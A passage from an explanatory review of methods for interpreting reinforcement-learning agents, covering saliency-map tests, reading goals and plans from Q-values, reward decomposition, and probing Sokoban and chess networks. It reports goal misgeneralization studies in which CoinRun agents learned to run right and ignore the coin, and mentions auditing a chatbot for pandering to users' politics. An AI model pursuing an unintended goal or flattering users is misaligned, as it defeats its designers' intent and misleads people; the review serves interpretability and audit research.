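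In Amidar, the maps highlighted the printed score almost as strongly as the player's character, so perhaps the agent used the score to find its way around the board. The experimenters changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent collected less reward, by different amounts, so the score did matter, as the maps had suggested. But the score remained about equally salient throughout. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations was statistically significant, but the p-values in their appendix are below 0.001 for three. Even the strongest correlation explains less than 8% of the variation.

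**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** The maps seemed to highlight enemies when they came close to the player, suggesting that the agent had learned to watch for them. In 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect. Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for the perturbation maps, but their appendix lists correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, so closer enemies did score slightly higher. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a significant relation, at −0.13.

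All three hypotheses failed when tested. Atrey and colleagues chose behaviours that looked unusual, interesting or popular rather than a random sample, so the result is weak evidence of how often such claims fail in general. Huber and colleagues add that a failed hypothesis doesn't show whether the map misrepresented the agent or the observer misread an accurate map. In Breakout, for example, the agent may have learned to use tunnels only on one side of the screen. The map would then have been right about the original frame, and the observer would have been wrong to generalise from it.

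Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. The oxygen case shows how well this can work, and it only required watching the agent play.

### Newer evaluations of agents

Researchers have been slow to take up this advice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still finds that they use saliency maps for agents mainly for exploratory analysis, with few systematic measurements. It proposes tracking how an agent's maps change during training. It also cites work from 2021 in which the perturbation maps of PPO agents gradually became more similar to records of where human players look, and the agents with the largest increases in similarity also tended to play better. This makes the maps look meaningful, but the evidence is again that they agree with people.

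*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual fidelity test for agents. The tester removes the features that an explanation marks as critical, lets the agent play, and measures how much its performance drops. Removing the features marked as unimportant should make little difference. The test measures actual play, so inflated Q-values can't improve the result, as they can in the insertion test. But it requires an environment for the agent to play in. An agent may also play badly because the altered frames are unfamiliar, so the drop is informative only when compared with the drop from removing the same number of pixels chosen by another map or at random.

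### How fragile the tests are

Test results for image classifiers also depend on the perturbation, as they did in the Atari benchmark, according to recent studies. In 2026, Poolpol and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on a breast-scan classifier by deleting image patches, most salient first. They scored each method by the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. When they replaced the patches with black, random maps scored 0.355 and the five methods that explain a specific diagnosis scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so those methods barely differed from chance. When they made the network skip the patches, random maps scored 0.512 and the best two methods scored 0.336.

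The likely reason is that their black patches had values far outside anything in the scans, and such a patch disrupts the classifier wherever it is placed. Making the network skip a patch avoids this problem but requires access to the network's internals.

Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the maps of those five methods over all diagnoses, so the maps no longer explained a particular one. This worsened the score of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method and one of the best two, from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to chance. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it adds up the changes over all actions.

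A more basic problem is that different definitions of fidelity can conflict even when the measurements are perfect. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common measures. *Sufficiency* keeps only the features an explanation names and measures how much of the output is lost, so a small loss is good. *Comprehensiveness* removes those features, so a large loss is good. *Infidelity* uses the explanation's scores to predict how the output will change under various perturbations and measures the error. Any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

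A chess position can show this for the first two. Suppose a move is worth 1 without support. It gains 3 if at least one of two guards is on the board and 1 if a bishop is, so it is worth 5 with all three pieces. One explanation highlights guard 1, and another highlights the bishop.

| Piece named | Value with only that piece | Loss (lower is better) | Value without that piece | Loss (higher is better) |
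|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Bishop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The sufficiency test scores the guard higher than the bishop, because the guard alone almost justifies the move. The comprehensiveness test scores the bishop higher, because the second guard can replace the first if it is removed. Insertion and deletion tests can disagree in the same way, since insertion resembles sufficiency and deletion resembles comprehensiveness.

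Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is wrong. The word "faithful" doesn't specify what claim an explanation makes about the model, so the evaluator has to choose a claim that suits the purpose and justify the choice. In the chess example, the measure that ranks the bishop higher suits a player who wants to know which piece can safely leave, while the other is better for a player who wants to know what makes the move possible.

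A method can also score well because it was optimised for the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the ranking of features directly for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. This is the right approach if those curves are what the user cares about. Otherwise, it also exploits any fault in the test, as tuning on the insertion metric may have done in the Atari benchmark. The paper's evaluation uses two kinds of perturbation because the choice of perturbation affects the scores.

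*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) goes further and considers the measures too unreliable to rank saliency methods. But it also cites a study of ordinary object recognition in which several methods beat a random baseline, even after correction for multiple comparisons. A similar check on an agent needs only queries to its Q-function. If each step inserts 84 pixels, one insertion curve for an Atari frame takes about 85 queries. Testing a map against ten random maps, with missing pixels filled first with black and then with noise, takes fewer than 2,000 queries.

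## Can an agent's goal or plan be read from its Q-values?

People who watch an agent often want to know its goal and what it expects to happen on the way there, but a saliency map shows neither. Yau and colleagues proved in 2020 that, in general, no method can use an agent's trained Q-function to recover the future the agent expects.

### Where an action leads

The proof is a counterexample, a small chain of decisions with rewards of 2 and 1 in which more than one policy is optimal. In a similar chain, a delivery robot can leave its depot by the left door, which leads to a bridge, or by the right door, which leads to a tunnel. At the bridge and at the tunnel, driving on earns 2 and turning back earns 1, and either choice ends the trip. With γ = 1, both doors have a Q-value of 2, so no one can tell from the Q-values whether the robot will cross the bridge or take the tunnel.

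This argument against explaining plans is weaker than it looks because it depends on a tie, and programs usually break ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the first action on the list. Exact ties are also rare in the output of a neural network. An explainer who knows where each action leads doesn't need to recover the plan from the Q-values. They can take the greedy action, look up the next state, query the agent there and repeat. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow an engine's planned line this way.

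A small change to the example gives a stronger argument. Suppose leaving by the left door also earns 1, so the robot clearly prefers it. Now compare two buildings that differ only in where the doors lead:

| | Building 1 | Building 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left door leads to | Bridge | Tunnel |
| Right door leads to | Tunnel | Bridge |
| Q-values at the depot (left, right) | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Q-values at the bridge (drive on, turn back) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
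| Q-values in the tunnel (drive on, turn back) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

Every Q-value is the same in both buildings and there are no ties, so the robot goes left in both. But you can't tell from the Q-values alone whether going left takes it over the bridge. If the robot stores its Q-values in a table, the two trained robots are identical, so inspecting their internals wouldn't help either. A neural network may contain information that isn't in its outputs, and some researchers have found traces of plans inside networks.

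This version relies on the bridge and the tunnel having the same value. If they didn't, an explainer who knew the rewards and the discount factor could sometimes work out the next state. In the corridor from the first section, going up from s2 has a Q-value of 0.729 and earns no reward, so with γ = 0.9 the next state must have a value of 0.81, and only s1 does. But an explainer with Q-only access doesn't know the rewards. Without them, any guess about where the actions lead fits any Q-function, because some set of rewards always makes the two consistent.

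Agents that take a goal as input reveal more. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent of this kind determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a bounded error. The method offers the agent two goals and records which one it pursues. Suppose a push opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent can aim to open it either at most k times in ten pushes or more than k times. At k = 6, "more than" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. At k = 7, "at most" is better, with a 62% chance. A good agent therefore switches goals between k = 6 and k = 7, which indicates that a push opens the door about two times in three.

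*World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that real agents don't perform equally well on every goal. It instead examines one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Neither method works on an ordinary DQN agent, which has a single goal fixed in training.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside each Q-value, the agent stores a *belief map*, H(s, a), which lists how often it expects to take each action in each state from then on, with later visits discounted by γ. Each step of Q-learning updates both:

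Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(next, a\*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(next, a\*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward, "next" is the state that followed, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

After training in the corridor, two of the belief maps look like this:

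| Map for | s1, down | s2, down | s2, up | s3, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going down from s1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Going up from s2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.729 |

The second map shows the detour, which goes up to s1 and then down through s2 and s3. The only reward is 1, for going down from s3. Multiplying each entry in a map by its reward and adding the results gives the agent's Q-values, which are 0.81 for the first map and 0.729 for the second.

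Yau and colleagues prove that the maps (H) multiplied by the rewards equal the Q-values throughout training if Q and H both start at zero. Both updates use the same step, learning rate and next action, so if the two match before an update, they still match afterwards. Even while the Q-values are wrong, the map therefore shows the mistaken expectations behind them. Programmers sometimes start Q-values high to encourage exploration, which breaks the match until the agent has unlearned the starting values.

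A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, asked what belief maps add to running the agent forward in a simulator, "which is a pretty easy thing to do". They add information when the agent's expectations are out of date. Suppose a wall blocks the passage between s2 and s3 after training. A simulator shows the agent walking into the wall. The belief map explains why it keeps walking, because the map still shows it passing through s3 to collect the reward. The reviewer accepted that such mismatches probably matter in practice but wanted more experiments to show it.

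Yau and colleagues demonstrated the maps on blackjack, a pole-balancing task and the taxi game. In blackjack the states are card totals, so the map for drawing a card forecasts the agent's later totals. If an agent holds 15, counts no ace as 11, and stops at 16 or above, an accurate map has 1/13 for each total from 16 to 21. The remaining 7/13 is the chance of going bust, which ends the game. These values assume γ = 1 and an unlimited deck. In the taxi game, the map shows the cab's expected route.

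Another reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper pointed out that belief maps can add substantially to the memory and computation that Q-learning needs. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so a table of Q-values holds 3,000 numbers, while a full set of belief maps holds 9 million. In deep Q-learning, networks have to approximate both the Q-values and the maps, and the guarantee no longer holds because the errors in the two approximations can differ.

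After training, someone could still estimate a similar map by counting which states follow each action in recorded play. That map would describe what happens under the agent's policy, but like the simulator, it would not show that the agent still expects to get through the bricked-up passage.

### Working back to the reward

The goal is easier to recover than the plan, at least on paper. The Q-function of an optimal agent satisfies an equation that gives the reward when rearranged:

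r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × average of max Q(next, ·)

The average is over the states the action can lead to. In the corridor, the formula correctly gives 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0 for going up from s2, and 1 − 0 = 1 for going down from s3, which ends the episode.

The formula requires the discount factor and the dynamics, which can't be obtained by querying the Q-function. The next table shows the results of applying the formula to the same six Q-values with the correct discount factor and dynamics, with γ = 0.5, and with the destinations of the two actions in s2 swapped.

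| Step | Correct facts | γ = 0.5 | Destinations from s2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, down | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| s2, up | 0 | 0.324 | −0.171 |
| s2, down | 0 | 0.4 | 0.171 |
| s3, up | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| s3, down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent appears to receive a positive reward for almost every step if the discount factor is wrong, and a penalty for going up from s2 if the destinations are wrong. Neither mistake can be detected from the Q-values, because they are exactly optimal for the reward function in each column.

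Even an explainer with all the right facts may not be able to identify a unique reward. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, an exact Q-function determines the reward completely if the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the Q-function determines only the average reward for each state and action. Suppose an action leads to a meadow or a swamp with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for the meadow and 0 for the swamp give the same Q-value as 1 for each, or as 102 and −100.

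The paper works out what other kinds of data leave open, assuming unlimited amounts of each and known dynamics:

| What the explainer knows | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | How an action's average reward divides among the states it can lead to |
| The action probabilities of an agent that chooses by a softmax of its advantages | The same, plus any potential-based shaping |
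| Recorded play by that agent | The same again, plus all rewards for steps that play never reaches |
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of play | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

The last row assumes a judge who makes more mistakes the closer two stretches are in value. The error rate then shows the size of each difference, which error-free judgments would not.

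Q-values therefore reveal more about the reward than behaviour does. The corridor agent and its twin, which used the state value as a shaping potential, behave identically, and only their Q-values show that they trained on different rewards. However, the reward recovered from Q-values is the one used in training, including any shaping bonuses. For the original DQN, that would be the clipped reward, not the game's score.

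All three versions of the split between meadow and swamp lead to the same actions in the original environment, but their average rewards can differ once the environment changes. If the action now leads to the meadow 90% of the time, its average reward is 1.8 under the first version, 1 under the second and 81.8 under the third. The paper proves that, for any action whose transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old Q-values can give any average reward in the new environment.

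### Errors in a learned Q-function

A deep network's Q-values are approximate, and subtracting one large number from another magnifies the errors. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step forever and γ = 0.99, every correct Q-value is 100. If the network's values are off by up to 1%, the recovered reward can be anywhere from −0.99 to 2.99, so the explainer can't tell whether the agent was rewarded or penalized.

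Errors that are the same everywhere mostly cancel. If the network overestimates every Q-value by 10, the recovered reward is only 0.1 too high. Errors that vary from state to state do much more harm, and they are likely to be worst in states that the agent rarely visits.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues describe an agent that learned a separate Q-function for each type of reward. Some of these Q-functions predicted large gains from rewards that are never positive, such as a penalty for high speed. They traced the error to early training, when the optimiser pushed some values slightly above zero. Later updates used those values as targets and amplified them. They doubt anyone would have noticed the error from the sum of the Q-values alone.

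### Splitting the Q-value into parts

That agent came from an experiment in *reward decomposition*, which separates the types of reward from the start. In the game Lunar Lander, for example, a spacecraft gets separate rewards for landing safely, crashing and using fuel. The agent learns one Q-function for each type and chooses the action with the highest total Q-value.

The update rule determines what each Q-function predicts. An earlier algorithm, HRA, trains each Q-function as if the agent would go on to pursue that type of reward alone. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its Q-function for gold was trained as if the agent would go for the gold next, and its Q-function for treasure as if it would go for the treasure. The total counted both rewards, although taking the treasure ends the game. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead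 update every Q-function using the action with the highest total. They prove that, with a table of values, each Q-function then converges to what the agent will actually collect of that reward.

One way to explain a choice between two actions is to subtract one action's set of values from the other's and find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing the engine scores higher than waiting by 4 on safety, 3 on speed and 1 on angle, but lower by 5 on fuel and 1 on wear. Safety and speed total 7, which outweighs the disadvantages' total of 6, so the explanation includes those two and leaves out angle. It also includes fuel, because the fuel disadvantage of 5 is larger than the safety advantage of 4, which shows why speed is needed too.

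In Lunar Lander, this showed that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance to the landing pad, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Potential-based shaping rewards should cancel when two actions are compared, so either the shaping rewards in this game aren't potential-based or the agent had learned their values badly.

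Another way to split a Q-value is by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to a treasure chest worth 4. With γ = 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for down and 3.26 for up, which look much alike. Their agent outputs a list of expected rewards, one for each coming step:

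| Direction | Now | +1 step | +2 | +3 | +4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes give a total reward of 4, and the drone goes down because the coins come sooner on that route. A Q-value is a sum of rewards, so the individual rewards can't be recovered from it.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games to predict their rewards in this way. The old agent acts as a teacher for the new one, which first learns from stored play and then plays 4 million steps itself. In one run, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than their teachers (399 against 387 in Breakout, for example). Training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

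The lists show that the agent expects to score about every 15 steps in Breakout and every 8 or 9 in Space Invaders. In Seaquest, they show that holding fire for a moment only delays a reward. They also make it possible to draw a separate saliency map for each future reward. In Breakout, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead, and the bricks mattered more for the reward 40 steps ahead. An ordinary saliency map of the Q-value combines the two. But all these explanations describe the retrained agent. Its Q-values came close to its teacher's, so it is a plausible stand-in, though two agents can have the same Q-value and still expect rewards at different times.

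### Running the agent forward

With a simulator, an explainer can split the reward in both ways without retraining anything. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for a soft actor-critic agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and a language model picks a tool to answer it. For questions about expected outcomes, the tool simulates the agent from the chosen state and action and records the rewards. A language model also rewrites the reward code to report each component separately. In one case, the resulting breakdown showed that the agent first corrected the level in the second tank and only later reduced the errors in both tanks it had to control.

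The simulator can also test alternatives. When a user asked for the opposite of what the agent had done, the water level in one tank no longer moved briefly in the wrong direction, but the same problem got worse in the other tank. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 96.6% of 90 test questions. This figure measures how well the system understands questions and is only weak evidence that its explanations are right.

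Like SVERL's outcome scores, a simulated future describes what will actually happen, which may differ from what the agent's Q-values predict. For example, if the simulated rewards add up to 40, a Q-value of 70 is too high, and the breakdown shows which rewards the agent does not receive.

An explainer can guess an agent's intentions from recordings of its play, without its code or reward function. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) describe each situation with a few statements that people understand, then count how often each action follows and where it leads. The user proposes desires, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the graph gives a number for how strongly the agent seems to intend each one at any moment.

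| Method | What it adds to the Q-values | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Belief map | Expected future states and actions | The training run |
| Reward decomposition | A value for each type of reward | The training run, with separate rewards |
| Temporal decomposition | The expected reward at each step | The agent as teacher, stored play and a simulator for retraining |
| TalkToAgent | A simulated future, split by reward type and time | The policy, a simulator and the reward code |
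| Policy graph | Estimates of intentions | Recorded play and a list of possible desires |

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) proposes a test of whether explanations help people recognise an agent's goal. The experimenters train several agents in the same environment with different reward functions, then show people a state with an explanation and ask which goal the agent was pursuing. The test has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, unlike the comparisons with chess experts. But that answer is right only if each agent pursues the reward it was trained on.

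### Choosing states that separate two goals

Agents sometimes learn a different goal from the one their designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right lead to the same actions in normal levels, so watching the agents play those levels could not have shown which goal they had learned.

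*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same result. It also found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in the level if training varied its position within the last 20%. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels.

An explainer with Q-only access can run a similar test. Suppose a green light always marks the rewarded end of the corridor during training. The explainer moves the light to the top and queries s2. If the agent has learned to go to the light, its Q-values should be about 0.9 for up and 0.729 for down. If it has learned to go to the bottom, they should not change. This one query can distinguish between these goals, and the gap between the Q-values shows how clear the agent's preference is.

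Langosco and colleagues interpreted their agents' value estimates in much the same way. They trained the agents with PPO, so they had state values but no Q-values. Across 950 images, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference.

These value estimates were a poor guide to the agent's goal. When the experimenters made the end wall passable, the estimates peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The value network had learned to assign high values near the wall, while the policy network had learned to go right. This mismatch can't occur in an agent that acts greedily on its Q-values, but it could in a soft actor-critic agent, which has a separate policy network.

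A single test can also mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it lay elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin, because a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The path to the right often runs through the coin, and the small difference may just come from the first agent dodging monsters and lava better.

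The altered state may also be so unfamiliar that the agent's Q-values no longer reflect its goal. The CoinRun agents could clearly still play the game, but a few Q-values for one strange frame can't show that. Langosco and colleagues suggest a formal check that compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. In a small grid world, the check gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck. The check requires whole paths and a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments.

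The explainer also has to think of the right alternative goals to test. Moving the coin ruled out the coin as the goal, but it took a passable wall to distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall". In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did, but the result doesn't show whether it would also go for a yellow wall. Each query rules out only the goals that would have produced a different answer, so however many states the explainer tries, goals that differ only in the untried states can't be told apart.

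## What does access to the agent's internals add?

Queries show how a Q-value varies with the input, but only the internals show the steps that produce it. In a neural network, the internals are the weights and the *activations*, which are the numbers each layer computes from a given input and passes to the next.

Researchers have used access to trained agents' internals to find plans inside them. The best-studied cases are an agent for the puzzle game Sokoban and a chess network. Both output preferences between moves instead of Q-values, but the same methods would work on a network that outputs Q-values.

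### Decoding a plan and editing it

A *probe* is a small separate model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Suppose a layer has two activations for each square of a grid, and the probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box left from a given square or never push one from it. Training gives the probe a pair of weights for each answer, say (2, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "never". If the square's activations are (1, 0.5), "left" scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and "never" scores −0.5, so the probe predicts "left".

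An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it. An *intervention* tests whether the agent uses it by changing the activations and letting the network continue from there. Adding the weights for "never" to the activations gives (0, 1.5), and the two scores become −1.5 and 1.5. The probe now predicts "never". If the agent also stops pushing the box left, the activations the probe uses affect the agent's behaviour.

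In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied both techniques to Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their agent is a recurrent network with no built-in model of the game. It has three layers, each with 32 activations per square, and runs three rounds of computation before every move. One set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square.

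The probes predicted far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed most of what they predicted. Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded routes matched its later moves more closely after each round of computation.

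Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long route. They added the "never" weights to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

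| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely from one set of random weights to the next, so disturbing the activations may sometimes be enough to make the agent leave the short route. The trained probes still did much better in every layer. A saliency map of the same board could show that a wall matters for the next move, but not which way the agent will go around it. Belief maps could show the direction, but they require recording while the agent learns, whereas Bush and colleagues decoded these plans from an agent that was already trained.

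*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the computation in a recurrent Sokoban network. The network stores future moves in particular groups of activations, and the weights between these groups encode how each move changes a position. This lets the network extend a route step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative can form. No number of queries could establish this account, because a network with different wiring could choose the same moves.

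### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied whether the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, run without its usual search, works out future moves internally or relies on rules of thumb. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

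Jenner and colleagues mainly used *activation patching*. They ran Leela on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for instance one with a piece added or removed. They then ran it on the puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela became much less likely to choose the right move, those activations carried information it needed. They picked alterations that changed Leela's choice a lot but hardly affected the weaker network, because a simple rule of thumb would probably miss such details.

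The square where White's second move would land (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive square in each puzzle gave an average drop of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

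Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the destination square of the second move to that of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted where White's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

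SARFA couldn't have found this, because it can't score empty squares, and the future move's destination is empty unless the move is a capture. Even a saliency map that scored h4 would show only that the agent's choice depends on that square, not that the network stores a future move there.

These puzzles were chosen because they are hard to solve without looking ahead, so they don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that the network considers several lines, but the behaviour varied greatly with the position.

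### Plans that the network computes but doesn't follow

A probe can find a plan that the agent never carries out. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations of each Leela layer straight into the network's output stage to see which move it would output if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different one. Using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 of these "forgotten" ones.

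The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the winning side's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Patching gave similar results, so the information had some influence on the output. But anyone who decoded the winning line and assumed that Leela would play it would have predicted the wrong move every time.

Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations of a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, and Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that Leela had previously failed, but it also failed 129 that Leela had previously solved.

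Queries alone could have revealed part of this. Leela also estimates the outcome of the game from any position, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it gives the player a better chance of winning after the right move than after the move it picks. An explainer who knows the rules could find that contradiction by querying the positions after the two moves. Finding where Leela loses the solution requires access to its internals. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the last part of the final layer.

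### Following an agent through training

Internal access can also include earlier versions of the agent. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* tracks which objects matter to an agent as it learns. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to give each pixel credit for the network's output, then adds up the credit for each object, such as the ball or the paddle, over 50 frames. Repeating this on the same frames for *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training, shows how each object's share of the credit changes.

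In Breakout agents trained with four different algorithms, credit first moved from the bricks and the printed score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents played noticeably better. Later, the bricks' share of the credit rose to about 60% in DQN and a close relative, QR-DQN, but stayed around 20% in A2C and PPO.

To test whether this difference mattered, the experimenters changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the colour of the wall had no measurable effect on any of them. Scores in the normal game did not predict these failures, since QR-DQN scored about as well there as A2C and PPO.

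LRP requires the weights, but the main Breakout findings don't seem to depend on it. The early similarity between the algorithms, their later divergence and the reliance of DQN and QR-DQN on the bricks also appeared in perturbation maps, which can be computed from outputs alone. So someone who could query every checkpoint might have found the same things without the weights. Querying only the finished agent could have revealed the reliance on bricks, but not when it developed.

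### The case for internal access, and the replies

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for rigorous audits, partly because it can't support reliable explanations. One reason they give is that a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out, unless the auditor can assume something about the function. The small corridor agent is an exception if its six pixels can only be on or off, because 64 queries then cover every possible input. There are far too many possible Atari frames to query them all.

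Weights can supply such an assumption, for example a limit on how fast the output can change. If the first layer of a two-layer network can magnify a change in its input by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the output can't change by more than 6 times the change in the input, anywhere in the input space. Limits calculated this way are guaranteed to hold, but in deep networks they are often too loose to be useful.

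Casper and colleagues also object that black-box explanations can only attribute outputs to input features, often fail to identify what causes an output, and are open to manipulation. With internal access, an auditor can examine what information the system has. Their example is an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Querying the chatbot can only produce examples of it behaving well or badly. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

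This argument is sound in principle, because a network's output can't depend on information that is absent from its activations. In practice, a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier couldn't extract the information, which may be stored in a form that a simple probe misses. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

Access to the internals doesn't make an explanation faithful, either. Some gradient and propagation maps fail the randomisation check, so they show little about what the network learned. The weights can also be hard to interpret, even when all of them are available. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. The model did local arithmetic accurately and recovered some real structure, but the experiments found no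 evidence that it could trace the computation of an arbitrary network. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

The most relevant direct comparison uses small networks that predict a patient's risk of death. Like a Q-function, each takes a list of features and returns a number. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted a relationship in each of several networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold, and asked GPT-6 Astra to find it. With the weights of a 3,457-weight network in its prompt but no tools, the model succeeded in only four of six runs under the standard instruction. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. The tool gave access to the weights in 27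 of these runs and only to the network's predictions in 12, and the model's descriptions were about equally accurate either way.

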